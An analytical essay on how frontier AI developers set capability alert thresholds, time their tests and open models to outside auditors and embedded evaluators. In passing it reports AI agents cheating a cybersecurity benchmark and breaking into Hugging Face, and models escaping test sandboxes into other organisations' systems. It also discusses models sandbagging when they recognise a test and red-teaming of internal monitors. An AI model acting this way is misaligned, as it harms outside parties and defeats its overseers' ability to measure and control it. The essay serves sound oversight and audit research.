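Suppose the measure of ability is the length of task a model can complete, and this length doubles every D months. Tests are I months apart and safeguards take S months to build. E is the elicitation gap written as a ratio, so E = 1.5 means that an attacker could get the model through tasks half as long again as the testers managed. Then

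alert threshold = capability threshold ÷ (E × 2^((I + S) ÷ D))

The formula adds I and S to cover the worst case, in which the model scores just under the alert threshold at one test and keeps improving until the next. The developer starts building only after that second test, and the model continues to improve during that work.

Recent estimates of the doubling time D are about four months. At that rate, task length grows about 1.7 times in three months and 2.8 times in six. METR's January 2026 estimate was shorter, at 89 days. At that rate, task length doubles in about three months and roughly quadruples in six.

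As an invented example, take a capability threshold at hacking tasks that would occupy an expert for 40 hours, with E at 1.5.

| Time between tests | Time to build safeguards | Alert threshold if D is four months | Alert threshold if D is 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | None, already built | 15.9 hours | 13.1 hours |
| 6 months | None, already built | 9.4 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 3 months | 6 months | 5.6 hours | 3.2 hours |
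| 6 months | 6 months | 3.3 hours | 1.6 hours |

A higher alert threshold is more useful because fewer harmless models set it off. Testing every three months instead of every six raises the threshold by a factor of 1.7 to 2, and having the safeguards ready raises it by a factor of 2.8 to 4. An alert threshold of 1.6 hours would be worthless today because leading models passed it long ago. A developer whose calculation gives such a low number has run out of warning time and should already be building the safeguards.

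Poor elicitation can require more margin than either delay. In AISI's tests, raising the token limit alone lengthened the leading models' horizon about sevenfold. A tester who used the lower limit and assumed E was 1.5 would have set the alert far too high.

Companies seldom publish how long a safeguard takes to build, but Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives one dated example. On 19 February 2026, the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks, the tricks that get past a model's safeguards, in its filters for chemical and biological weapons. Its internal method had to match everything found by the hundreds of people in its public reward programme. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of doing this by 1 January 2027, and reports that it finished on 6 October, after seven and a half months. If task length doubles every four months, it grows about 3.7 times in that period.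 The filters were already running, so this was the time needed to improve how a safeguard is tested, and a new safeguard could take longer.

A developer can take S out of the formula by agreeing to halt training as soon as the alert goes off. The model then doesn't improve while the engineers work, so a small margin is enough, but the delay is of unknown length. With a large margin the developer can keep training, but it will sometimes build expensive safeguards for a model that turns out not to need them.

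### Testing by the calendar

When tests follow a fixed calendar, the improvement between them depends on the pace of progress. If that pace doubles, six months bring as much improvement as twelve did before. A 2.8-fold rise in six months becomes an eightfold one, and a margin sized for the old pace is much too small. The pace may already be increasing this much. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

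The doubling times are also uncertain, because METR and others measured them on task sets that now contain few tasks the strongest models can't do. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, a thirteenfold range that equals more than a year's growth at a four-month doubling time. A developer with such an imprecise estimate can't say how many months it has left. It can assume the upper end of the range, or test after a set amount of improvement instead of a set number of months.

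### Anthropic's sixfold margin

Anthropic's 2023 policy used both kinds of trigger. The company would test its models every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It would also test them after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. Effective compute rises when training methods improve as well as when the developer uses more chips.

The tests were meant to give warning at a sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. If the danger point is 600 units, the alert is at 100. A model at 99 units passes, and by the next test, at four times the compute, it has reached 396 and triggers the alert. Training can then continue to about one and a half times that amount while the testers finish their work. If the margin were only fourfold, the alert would be at 150, and a model that passed at 149 would be at 596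 by the next test, with almost no room left.

A margin measured in compute runs out sooner when progress speeds up, and the engineers building the safeguards may not be working any faster. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, a sixfold margin lasts about ten months. If the pace doubles, so that compute grows ninefold every six months, the same margin lasts about five.

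The scheme also required someone to convert compute into test results. Anthropic listed five sample tasks for autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself and survive without human help. Each task would take an expert between two and eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and passing at least half the tasks triggered the alarm. The alarm was sensitive enough that a model with a true success rate of 10% on every task would have triggered it about three times in four. But Anthropic could not tell from the result whether the model was two, six or 20 times below the danger point without knowing how success on such tasks rises with compute.

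In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several lapses. It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several answers. In one field, the company had relied on observation and rough predictions instead of designing its tests to establish the sixfold margin, because its methods could not confidently predict the size of a margin.

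The three days hardly matter, since the length of tasks AI systems can complete grows by less than 2% in that time, even if it doubles every four months. The missing margin was a much bigger problem, because testing at fourfold intervals was safe only if the alert was set more than fourfold below the danger point. Anthropic judged the risk minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

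The policy that Anthropic adopted that month kept the fourfold trigger, dropped the sixfold figure, and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. Staff had to argue that a model was far enough below a threshold and estimate informally how further scaling and research would change its results. Anthropic explained that testing every three months had led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. This is a fair point, since rushed tests widen the elicitation gap. By the formula above, though, the longer interval raises the required margin by a factor of at least 1.7, so the change makes the company safer only if more careful testing narrows the gap by a larger factor.

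Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, contains neither a testing interval nor a numerical margin. Its deadlines apply to publications:

- Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report describes the company's models as they stood on a date no more than 30 days earlier.
- When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, it publishes an analysis of the new one.
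- When it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

The 30 days run from the company's own determination, so a slow assessment also postpones the deadline. An internal model that is much better only at designing weapons doesn't trigger the deadline, and Anthropic need not publish an analysis of it until release. If Anthropic publishes no update between Risk Reports, the public's information can be seven months old when the next one appears. If task length doubles every four months, it grows to about 3.4 times its starting value in that time. Anthropic's staff may well test far more often, but the policy no longer requires them to.

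### Google DeepMind's early-warning tests

Google DeepMind builds the margin into the tests. In the February 2025 version of its framework, each critical level has a set of early-warning tests with an alert threshold. The company tests its most powerful models regularly and runs extra tests when a model is a large advance on its predecessor. It tries to give the models the kinds of tools real users would have, and updates the tests as elicitation improves.

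When a model reaches an alert threshold, developers may test it further to find out how close it is to the critical level. Google DeepMind also draws up a response plan, and internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review it. Anthropic's 2023 policy instead required an immediate pause in training unless the next level of protection was ready. A mild response makes it easier to set the alert threshold low, because a false alarm takes up only a few weeks of testers' time. But a mild response protects nobody unless the company follows it with something stronger, and Google DeepMind's framework said only that the company might put development on hold if it could not find adequate safeguards.

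The tracked levels that Google DeepMind added in 2026 mark capabilities that are risky in themselves, unlike alert thresholds, which are test scores used as early warning of a more dangerous capability.

### Predicting a capability before training

A developer that could predict a model's capabilities before training it would need far less margin. In 2023, Anthropic committed to writing an internal forecast before every training run, including how likely the model was to reach the next safety level. The forecasts were meant to inform its executives and board and did not bind the company.

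To make such a forecast, the developer trains several small models by the same method with increasing amounts of compute, tests each one, fits a curve to the results and extends it to the size it plans to build. This works well for forecasting how accurately a model predicts text, because the error falls smoothly as compute grows. But a capability threshold concerns a particular skill, and success at a long task can rise abruptly even when the underlying skill improves steadily. For example, suppose four models, each larger than the last, attempt an attack of 32 steps and fail if any step fails.

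| Model | Success rate at each step | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 80% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| Second | 85% | 0.6% | 5% |
| Third | 90% | 3.4% | 29% |
| Largest | 95% | 19% | 88% |

A tester who counts only complete attacks will most likely record zero for the first three models and then see the largest one succeed with no apparent warning. Recording each step would show the success rate rising by five points from one model to the next, so the tester could have predicted the last result. AISI's exercise The Last Ones shows a milder version of this effect. The count of complete attacks gave no warning that Mythos Preview would finish, but Claude Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps gave some.

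Step-by-step scores don't help when one step needs a skill that small models lack entirely, because those models all score zero on that step and there is no curve to extend. A change in training methods can also make a forecast wrong. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute, so a curve fitted to models trained the old way would have underestimated GPT-5.

In a more recent example, Mythos Preview scored about 16 points above Opus 4.5 on the capabilities index that Anterola and colleagues used, while the earlier trend would have predicted a gain of about six. A company that had scheduled its safeguards by that trend would have been some seven months late. This is a single case, the scores are approximate, and the forecast extends a trend over time instead of scaling up from small models. But it shows how large an error can be even when the trend covers the same company's models.

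Anthropic's position has changed little. In its changelog for 2024, Anthropic called a precise margin an "aspirational goal" that the science of testing could not yet support. Its August 2026 Risk Report still lists, as a limitation of its sabotage analysis, that capabilities might change suddenly with scale. Forecasts are accurate enough to help a developer decide which safeguards to start on, but not to replace a margin.

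### Four moments to test

A developer can test a model at several stages. Testing early leaves the developer more choices, but testing late more accurately measures the model people will use.

| Moment | What the developer can still prevent | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| During training | Any further growth in the model's abilities | Skills that appear only after later training |
| Before internal use | Misuse by staff, sabotage, and faster research with the model's help | Harm during training or testing, and better uses that staff discover later |
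| Before release | Misuse by the public | Whatever the model has already done inside the company |
| After an update or a new technique | Further misuse, if the developer controls access | Harm that has already happened |

#### During training

A half-trained model is hard to test fairly. Anthropic noted in 2023 that such a model has not yet had the slow and expensive fine-tuning that makes its abilities usable, and that its performance may not rise in step with compute. The company suggested giving it easier tasks or, at higher levels of danger, fully fine-tuning it just for the test. The second option is more reliable but costs more and delays the training run.

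#### Before internal use

For AI that speeds up AI research, testing just before public release is too late, because the danger begins when the company's own researchers start using the model. Anthropic's August report describes a review before internal deployment, but this doesn't address the risk from the tests themselves. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* mentions models that "went rogue and breached other companies during testing". A developer therefore needs secure isolation before the model's first hacking exercise, when it knows least about what the model can do.

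Anthropic has since added a delay at this stage. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow capability growth so that risk prevention can keep up. In the formula, slower growth means a larger D, so every existing margin lasts longer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, commits Anthropic to waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". The Straits Times reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days and said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time.

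Fourteen days is enough for automated hacking exercises but too short for a trial with novices or for finding out whether researchers work faster with the model. The wording also leaves the company free to use the model for other internal work from the first day. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that runaway self-improvement would take six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears. Six 14-day waits would then delay it by 84 days.

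Anthropic's other delay may add more margin. The company put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if its safeguards are not good enough by then. According to Scripps News, it is using the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computing systems that better protect model weights. The delay postpones the model, and the work done in the meantime shortens the time its safeguards will take.

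#### Before release and after updates

A test before release is the last chance to keep a dangerous capability from the public, though later tests still help if the developer can withdraw access. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would stop offering a model to new customers if earlier tests turned out to have understated what the model could do. It expected that the sixfold margin would make withdrawing the model from existing customers rarely necessary, but it later found that it could not establish that margin.

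Developers also change models without giving them a new name. A company that tested only at each new release would have missed the improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview on AISI's Cooling Tower exercise. Small updates can also add up, though each may be too minor to justify a full round of tests. If each update improves a model by 10%, the model will be about four times as capable after 15 updates. The developer therefore has to compare each update with the last fully tested version, not just the previous one.

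## Checking what a company does before release

A model can cross a capability threshold during training, or while only its developer's staff are using it. At that stage, outsiders can't test the model unless the developer lets them, and they may not know it exists. The developer chooses the tests, runs them, interprets the results and largely decides how much to publish.

A company can use a model extensively before the public hears of it. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report included an unreleased system called Model 2. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's staff were already using it heavily to write software, produce training data and automate other engineering tasks. Anthropic judged it a "noticeable improvement" on Mythos 5, then its strongest released model, for much of its internal work, though a smaller advance than Mythos Preview had been.

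Some capabilities first appear outside any planned test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Claude models have also escaped from supposedly sealed test environments and got into other organisations' systems. The harm in these cases came during testing, so a review that starts shortly before release is too late to prevent it.

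### What each degree of access can confirm

Outside access ranges from sending a model questions to working inside the company that built it.

| Access | What the outsider can do | What this can confirm | What the outsider still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send requests to the finished product and read its answers | The model has crossed a threshold, if it completes a task that demonstrates this | How much skill the refusals and filters hide |
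| Queries without safeguards | Do the same with a version that doesn't refuse, with the filters off | This version failed, or succeeded, under stated conditions | Whether further training would raise the score, and whether the company has a stronger model |
| Weights and internal records | Train the model further, study its inner workings, read test logs and repeat the company's tests | A particular model is below the threshold, with stated confidence, and the company tested it as described | Whether the records are complete, and whether anything has changed since |
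| Permanent presence | Follow training and internal use as they happen, and question staff | When a model reached an alert threshold, and what the company did next | Whether anyone is hiding a project from the outsiders |

Suppose a company says that its model was below the alert threshold in March, and that engineers tested it again in June before other staff began using it. An outsider who queries the model in July learns only what it can do in July. With a saved copy of the March version and the company's logs, the outsider could repeat the March test. An evaluator based at the company could also report whether staff waited for the June result.

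An evaluator who works inside the company doesn't necessarily have deep access to the model. An evaluator who attends every safety meeting may understand the company's decisions very well but still be unable to rule out a hidden skill if they can't train the model further.

### Why queries cannot rule a capability out

Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders need non-public information to check a developer's safety claims. Applied to capability thresholds, their reasoning has five steps:

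1. To certify that a model is below a threshold, an auditor must put an upper limit on what a capable attacker could get from it.
2. An attacker who steals the weights can remove the refusals and train the model further. An auditor who can only send queries can do neither.
3. A failed query has several possible causes. The model may lack the skill, refuse, run into a filter, or hold back because it recognises a test. The answer alone often doesn't show which.
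4. A query doesn't prove which model answered it, and it gives no information about stronger models that the company keeps for itself.
5. Queries alone can therefore show that a model has crossed a threshold, but they can't certify that a model, or everything the company has built, is below it.

The conclusion is too strong for weak models. If a model fails tasks far easier than those at the threshold, an auditor can allow generously for everything in steps 2 and 3 and still conclude that the model is below the threshold. The argument applies fully to models near the threshold, which are the ones a regulator most needs to check.

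A company could also weaken step 2 without giving up its weights by letting auditors submit training data, training the model on that data itself and returning the result for testing. Step 4 is harder to answer from outside. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical signatures of the models' outputs to confirm that the audited model is the one customers use, but that comparison can't reveal a separate internal model.

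Audits with deeper access cost more. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an audit that relies mainly on queries, $1 million or more for one that includes internal records, and several million dollars a year for continuous access. These are small sums for a leading developer. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing in 2025 was about $9 billion, so a $1 million audit would have added about 0.01%. The money would matter more to a small company, and even a large one may object to having its engineers spend time on auditors' questions just before a release.

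Secrecy is a more serious objection, because a leak of the weights could do more harm than the audit prevents. Brundage and colleagues reply that auditors need not take anything away, since they can work at the company's offices or on devices that it monitors. In mergers, companies already use "clean teams", whose members see the other side's confidential data but take no part in decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest.

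OpenMined, which develops privacy tools, has tried out its PySyft software with Anthropic and AISI, using protected areas inside computer chips. The aim is to let an auditor test a model without seeing its secrets, and to keep the auditor's questions hidden from the company. The trials have used only small systems that were not in commercial use.

These measures reduce the risk of theft, but they don't settle what an auditor may publish. A new training method may both explain why a model is dangerous and be the company's most valuable secret. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cites a person familiar with past dealings who described disputes and redactions over this kind of information.

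### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far they can rely on an audit. The last column gives the paper's January 2026 estimates of when each level would be feasible. The dates for the two highest levels assume large investments soon.

| Level | Length | What the auditor does | What can escape the auditor | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
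| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries several versions with filters on and off, reads the models' reasoning, reviews documents and interviews key staff | Skills that need expert elicitation, gaps between documents and practice, deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Repeats some of the company's tests, looks for deliberate underperformance, reads logs and decision records, interviews staff across departments | Problems outside the sample, undisclosed training, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
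| AAL-3, high | Several years | Has full access to every model, monitors computing and deployment continuously, and can examine any decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring or involves several parties | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Works alongside other independent teams, inspects sites without warning, and checks the chips and tamper-evident records | Entirely new ways of cheating | Perhaps late 2027 |

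The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor trusts the company. An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of what the company states. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence gathered directly, but assumes that the sample is representative and nobody is actively lying. An AAL-3 audit is meant to catch most concealment, and someone other than the company must pay for it. An AAL-4 auditor assumes that someone with plenty of money is determined to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might need audits of this kind to check each other's compliance with an agreement on AI safety.

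The paper's sample conclusion for an AAL-1 audit is "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". For a model near a threshold, that means "not ruled out". AAL-2 is the lowest level likely to support a verdict of "ruled out", because it is the first at which the auditor can remove every safeguard and investigate whether the model is underperforming on purpose.

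An audit can also be accurate about a company's best-known system but miss a riskier one, a problem Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". An AAL-1 audit of Mythos 5 could have been correct in every detail without mentioning Model 2. At AAL-2, auditors would probably have learned from the computing records and interviews about a model that staff used every day, unless the company was trying to hide it.

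Even a thorough audit goes out of date when the developer changes the model. The paper therefore recommends that audit findings lapse when the conditions they depend on no longer hold. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, look again after each major training run or release, and monitor the fastest-changing parts automatically. This would help with the small updates that add up between full rounds of tests.

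Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Several co-authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so their employers could gain from wider auditing. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless acknowledge the limits of what auditors can do, and they rate the best practice of late 2025 at only the lowest level.

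### What outside reviewers have seen

At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user, according to Brundage and colleagues. A few had more. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies, that it had worked with the British and American government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs to check key risks. OpenAI said it published their findings in documents such as the system card for its o3 model.

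AISI has also tested safeguards before and after release. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's account, from May 2025 AISI tried every week to get past the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, using tools that the public doesn't have. These tests measure how well the safeguards work, but a model with excellent safeguards can still be over a capability threshold. To check for that, testers need the safeguards weakened or removed, and OpenAI (2026) says in a post on outside cyber evaluations that it sometimes lowers them.

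Under an executive order of June 2026, the US government also asks developers for voluntary access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI submitted Astra, but the standards for the reviews are confidential, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose which companies took part. The reviews may help the government and the developers, but the public can't use them to check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

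Some reviewers have tested models that only the developers' staff could use. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR was studying the risk that AI agents inside these companies would act against their developers' wishes. It stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, a reader can't tell whether a redacted passage contains a trade secret or the main reason for concern.

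METR has also tested the systems meant to catch misbehaving agents. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026, and one person each from METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI later that year. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities, which a check on the models alone would have missed.

#### Reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

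Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which introduced Risk Reports, required outside review of a report only if two conditions held, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The report had to cover a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, leading research teams in fields important to international security. Anthropic also had to judge that it had significantly redacted the report. Anthropic assessed both conditions itself, so it largely controlled when the requirement applied.

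Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could also ask for an outside review, but it had not done so for the August report when thezvi wrote about it. Anthropic has still arranged several reviews. For its March 2026 review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR used the unredacted text, so it could judge whether the redactions were reasonable. For the February report's section on automated research, METR saw some of the internal evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the public version, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

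These reviews arrive late. METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's 14 August report, publishing the first review on 20 October and the second on 5 November, 83 days after the report. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by a factor of about 1.6 in that time. A late review can still correct the record and improve the next report, but the company will often have moved on to a stronger model.

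### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which developers would work with independent auditors or evaluators.

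On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. It said it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions. Reuters reports that six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the model's architecture.

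Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. METR is in the top tier, which has similar publication rights but gives access close to an employee's. SecureBio, a non-profit specialising in biological threats, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. The evaluator with the most relevant expertise for Anthropic's weapons thresholds therefore has the weakest right to publish, although Anthropic says it will consider expanding that right after the review.

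OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research is placing six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, whether models have done so in tests or internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect it.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which the company trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR had proposed a broader study.
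- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

The most detailed terms for each company can be compared directly.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | Covert behaviour by models, and whether safeguards would detect it |
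| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and staff |
| Company's control over publication | No veto, but it can require narrowly defined redactions | It can request redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Reviewer's reply | Can publicly question redactions | Can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

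Apollo also can't publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI staff unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so. The restriction protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip, but it also gives the company some control over evidence that exists only in employees' memories, such as a manager's instruction to skip a test.

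thezvi welcomes the four projects but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, they can speak only to certain people, and none of them is checking whether the company follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, which asked for less than Altman had promised. They also leave a gap in the monitoring of capability limits. All four projects concern models' behaviour or the company's safeguards, so none will establish whether an OpenAI model has crossed a capability threshold.

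With deep access to Anthropic, METR found in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR noted that the redactions also removed some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. Outsiders therefore could not fully check the reasoning behind the published result.

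### Staff who report problems

An employee may notice that a colleague has dropped an inconvenient test result long before an auditor asks for the records. Williams and Freund report that version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy gave staff an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations. It also let staff with ordinary clearance read unredacted Risk Reports, so many of them could compare what the company published with what they knew. The policy called for a third party to check once a year whether Anthropic had followed its main procedures.

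An internal channel works only if the people who receive the report act on it. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose legal protection for employees who report outside the company and, at the highest assurance level, rewards for those who disclose hidden computing. Paying for reports could encourage false ones, but an auditor can often check a claim about a hidden training run against electricity use or chip records.

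Employees' contact with outside evaluators may become a disciplinary matter. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account and says it remains committed to working with outside assessors.

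Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. The dismissals can still discourage other employees from answering evaluators' questions, because they don't know which disclosures the company will punish. An agreement between a company and its evaluators could reduce this problem by listing what staff may discuss and forbidding punishment for discussing it. According to Reuters, METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. These would also keep managers from learning who said what.

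### Reviewers who depend on the company

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their reviewers, and the reviewers need the companies' cooperation. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it model access and free tokens. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it is unlikely to need a developer's money soon. But it still needs access to their models, and a company that dislikes one report can refuse to cooperate on the next.

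Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, has closer ties to Anthropic than METR does. Anthropic will pay for the work, which Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is leading, and the two companies also run a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company from inside while doing other major business with it. Accenture may still do careful work, but an outsider would have good reason to give more weight to a favourable report from METR.

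Financial auditing has had the same problem. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as warnings about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. There are only a few frontier developers, so any firm that specialises in auditing them will depend on a few clients. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, requiring waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and paying auditors in ways that don't leave the choice to the company.

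A government could check companies itself, since it doesn't need their fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments could hire and keep enough experts or keep up with new models. They prefer private auditors under public supervision, as in finance. Anthropic's draft federal bill takes a similar approach. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each large developer and report imminent dangers within 72 hours. Registration would make it harder for a company to pick a lenient evaluator if the department set demanding standards and removed evaluators who failed to meet them.

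### Leaks and accidents

Every outside organisation with access to a model is another target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later searched METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator holding the weights of an unreleased model would attract far more capable attackers, which is a good reason to keep the weights on the developer's premises.

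Testing can also go wrong when no theft is involved. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that models had exceeded the intended limits of tests run by two outside partners. The tests needed weak safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but this made any mistake in isolating the models more dangerous. Excluding outside testers would not remove the danger, because the Hugging Face break-in began in OpenAI's own evaluation.

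### Too few qualified people

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs commented in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners, and predicted that METR's staff would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents they received. He supports the arrangement but regards it as a pilot.

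The shortage extends beyond METR. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that a proposal for federal rules relied on certified assessors and test methods that don't exist yet and would take several years to develop. Companies could use the shortage as an excuse to postpone outside review, but evaluators need that work to gain experience. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could give new auditing organisations a reason to form by committing to work with them.

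For now, regulators and developers have to decide where to send the auditors they have. Spreading them across every developer would produce many audits that only query the model and can't rule out that it has crossed a threshold. Regulators and developers would learn more about capability limits by placing most auditors at the few companies with the strongest models and giving them the weights, the records and enough time to use both.

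## Detecting undeclared training and research

Auditors can only examine work that a developer admits to. A company or state that has accepted a limit could still train a forbidden model at a secret site. It could also use a known data centre and tell inspectors that the chips were busy with something else. The argument that others would catch it has four premises:

1. Training a forbidden model takes a large number of specialised chips.
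2. Large numbers of chips leave traces, such as sales records, buildings and electricity use.
3. Inspectors who know where the chips are can tell forbidden work from permitted work.
4. They discover the forbidden work early enough to stop it.

If all four hold, nobody can count on training such a model in secret. They hold fairly well for the largest training runs but much less well for small ones.

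### How many chips a forbidden model takes

The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which can do just under 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. Chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second is a reasonable estimate. At that rate, ten thousand chips do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach the EU's compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

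| Chips | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

A developer can use fewer chips by training for longer, but only up to a point. A model that took five years to train on 16 chips would be out of date long before it was finished.

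The table leaves out improvements in algorithms. If they cut the operations needed to a third each year, a model that takes a thousand chips ten months to train today would take them about a month in two years. A developer can also start from a published model and do only the extra training. The first premise is therefore true of frontier models now, but it becomes less true every year for any fixed level of skill.

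### What a hidden data centre leaves behind

Sales records show who bought AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Investigators could probably trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips with no known owner. The largest hidden cluster could then contain no more than those million chips, but even 1% of them could perform 10²⁵ operations in a month. Investigators may also know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch has located the buildings that house about 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

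New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Governments could track every new chip from the factory to a declared site. If that worked, they would have to search for hidden stocks only once, when an agreement began.

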